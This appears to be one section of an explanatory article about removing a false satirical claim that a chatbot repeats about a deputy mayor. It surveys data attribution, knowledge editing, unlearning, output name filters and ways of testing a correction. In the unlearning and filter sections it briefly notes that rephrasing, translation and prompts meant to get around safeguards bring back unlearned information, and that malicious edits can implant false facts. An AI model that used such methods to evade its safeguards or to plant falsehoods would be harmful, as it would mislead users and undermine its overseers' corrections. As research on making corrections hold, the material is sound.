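A made-up example with two weights shows what H⁻¹ does. The loss has a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, and the answer's gradient is (1, 1). The satirical item has a gradient of (2, 1), so its influence is 2/4 + 1/0.5 = 2.5. A council report has a gradient of (4, 0), so its influence is 4/4 = 1. Without H⁻¹, the report would rank first, with a score of 4 to the satirical item's 3.

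The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which large models rarely reach. Their Hessian is also far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. The formula also considers only one document at a time, which is a problem for jokes because they spread in many copies. Removing one of a dozen copies may change nothing, so each copy could get a low score even if the copies together caused the answer.

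Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small models that they trained on either Wikipedia or openly licensed text. For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they also trained models without the sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland. They tried to trace the facts that only the full model had learned. On average, at most 26 percent of each method's ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names for the Wikipedia model, and at most 35 percent did for the other model. With one method, 66 percent of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names. A similar list for the lighthouse claim could consist largely of accurate reports about Orrevik. The researchers warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

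The retraining results also show how hard it is to remove a fact. Of roughly 660 facts that the full Wikipedia model could recall, the model trained without the supporting sentences could not recall 261. It could presumably infer some of the others from related text or guess them. That would be harder with a story as strange as the sale of a lighthouse.

Tracing is hardest when many documents repeat the claim. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, finetuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. TRAK, an established tracing method, found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when each appeared in 50. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost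 none of the right ones. Keyword search did well throughout because the facts involved unique names.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two causes. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document drowns it out. The usual loss also weakens the signal from exactly those tokens once the model has learned them. If the model gives a token probability p,

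gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

so for a "lighthouse" that the model predicts with 99 percent probability, only 1 percent of the signal remains. Using negative log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

A keyword search is the sensible way to start on Orrevik's complaint, because few texts contain both her name and "lighthouse". The staff could then use influence estimates to rank the texts it finds. To prove which texts caused the claim, they would have to retrain the model without the suspected ones, and no company is likely to do that for one complaint.

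### Teaching a model to name its sources

Tracing would be unnecessary if the model could name the document behind a claim. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to make a 1.1-billion-parameter model do this, using 100,000 documents about fictitious people.

1. They gave each document an identifier and trained the model on the documents with the identifiers inserted.
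2. They finetuned the model on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier.
3. They tested it on questions about the other half.

When the identifier followed every sentence, the model ranked the right document first for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. An identifier only at the start or end of each document worked poorly, unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before naming it. Placing the identifier after a claim teaches the model to get from the claim to its source, whereas a warning label should come before the claim to affect how the model learns it. A developer who wants both effects may need to mark satire both before and after its claims.

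The method did not carry over well to real text. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), Huang, Chen and colleagues used documents from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, along with new fictional documents. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on documents with their titles added at the end, only 2.4 percent of its citations were right on questions about the papers and the fictional documents. Adding machine-written exercises that went from a title to its facts and from a fact to its title raised the figures to 32.6 percent for the papers and 24.4 percent for the fictional documents, but the exercises contained about seven times as much text as the original documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 23 percent on Wikipedia questions and zero on the papers and Common Crawl.

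At these rates, most citations would still be wrong, and a model could attribute the lighthouse story to a newspaper that never printed it. But a correct citation would help, because a resident who saw that the story came from a satirical site would probably not believe it.

### Correcting what the chatbot retrieves

The retrieval error in Orrevik's case is the easier of the two to fix. The company can stop its system from using the forum post, or the forum can restore the word "Satire". The town could also publish a page about who owns the lighthouse. Slocum and colleagues' models readily accepted search results, so such a page might also counteract the absorbed claim, but only when search is on and finds the page. Other copies of the joke may still turn up.

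### Changing the weights

Removing the absorbed claim means changing the model's weights, and the most targeted way is to edit them directly. The developer changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, such as that Port Ennick owns the lighthouse. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) used such methods to implant false facts. The edited models usually gave the new fact when asked directly, but did much worse on questions requiring several steps of reasoning. An edited model might name the right owner of the lighthouse but still say that a private buyer pays for its repairs.

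*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tried making the same edit in several layers of the network, but editing six layers began to degrade the model's general language ability. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) uses a newer method that trains the model to reason step by step from edited facts. It reports an improvement of roughly 10 percent on rephrased questions over an earlier method of this type.

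Unlearning instead trains the model further so that it stops producing certain information but keeps its other abilities. The information often comes back when the question changes. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), earlier studies recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing questions, translating them or adding prompts meant to get around safeguards. *TULIP* (2026) found that two common methods, NPO and SimNPO, were much less effective on rephrased questions. Its own method, which changes the model's internal state at the point where the information becomes readable, held up well but weakened when the researchers stored the weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run.

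Conversation can also bring back a removed claim. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that many unlearning methods failed when there was earlier dialogue or when a follow-up asked the model to correct itself. Stronger unlearning held up better but made the model's answers worse in general.

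Further training can also bring back what a model has unlearned. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models on the forgotten text again. Models that had unlearned it through common methods quickly relearned the information. Those that had used the paper's own method relearned it more slowly, but not as slowly as models retrained without the text. If the lighthouse joke stays online, a later round of training could include it and undo the unlearning.

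Retraining without the joke is the most thorough way to remove an absorbed claim, if the search finds every copy. It is far too expensive to do for one person, but companies train new models regularly, so staff could add the joke to a list of texts to filter out before the next model's training and rely on weaker remedies until then.

### Blocking a name

An output filter stops an answer before it reaches the user, without changing the model's weights. In December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. Willison (2024) lists six, including David Mayer and Brian Hood, and points out that many belong to people who had complained about false statements by ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agreed to filter the statements about Hood, an Australian mayor, after he threatened to sue in 2023.

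A report in the AI Incident Database describes a fixed filter that acted on the output regardless of context. Rewording the question therefore did not help. 404 Media found that even a request to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the error.

 

The filter was crude. 404 Media pointed out that it affected everybody named David Mayer, and that it was unclear which one it was meant for. TechSpot later reported that the name worked again while the other five names stayed blocked. A filter on "Tamsin Orrevik" would likewise cut off a resident who asked how to contact the deputy mayor, and a teacher in another country who shares her name would get no help with her own CV. The chatbot might also fail to summarise council minutes that mention her.

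Such a filter doesn't reliably block the accusation, because the chatbot could still write that "the deputy mayor of Port Ennick" sold the lighthouse. Willison also notes that the block affected only ChatGPT's consumer apps, not the API that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A filter that looked for the claim and the person together would harm namesakes less, but it would have to recognise the claim in many wordings.

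### Which remedy fits which route

| Remedy | Retrieval error | Absorption | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or exclude the page | Removes the cause | Helps only with search on | Helps if search finds an accurate page |
| Edit the weights | Little effect while the page remains | Often changes direct answers, less often reasoning | Can fix one fact, but not the next invention |
| Unlearn the claim | Little effect while the page remains | Reduces it, but it may return | No source text to forget |
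| Retrain without the text | Little effect while the page remains | Most thorough, if every copy is gone | No source text to remove |
| Block the name | Hides the answer | Hides the answer | Hides the answer |

A confabulated claim has no source to remove, so training the model to admit that it does not know is a more promising remedy. To address Orrevik's complaint, the company needs to deal with both the forum post and the model's weights.

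### Testing the correction

The staff should repeat the original 120 conversations. They should also test the model with rephrased questions, other languages, longer conversations and tasks such as writing Orrevik's biography, because questions in their original wording are the easiest test to pass. The model should write out its answers, because multiple-choice tests alone can overstate how well unlearning worked, according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025).

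*Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores a model by its worst result over all the rewordings of a question, because an average can hide a failure. If the chatbot repeats the lighthouse story for only one of 20 rewordings, its average failure rate is 5 percent, but anyone who uses that wording still gets the accusation. The worst-case score would count this as a complete failure.

If the claim appears in none of 300 answers, the formula for missed claims gives 95 percent confidence that its true rate for those questions is below about 1 percent. A chatbot that answered 10,000 such questions about Orrevik could still repeat the accusation up to about 100 times.

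The staff must also check that the removal hasn't damaged correct answers. The chatbot should still say that Orrevik is deputy mayor and that Port Ennick has a lighthouse, and still answer questions about other people who share her name. They should also ask it what satirists have made up about her. A model that has unlearned the story can't answer that, but a system that retrieves the original item with its heading can.
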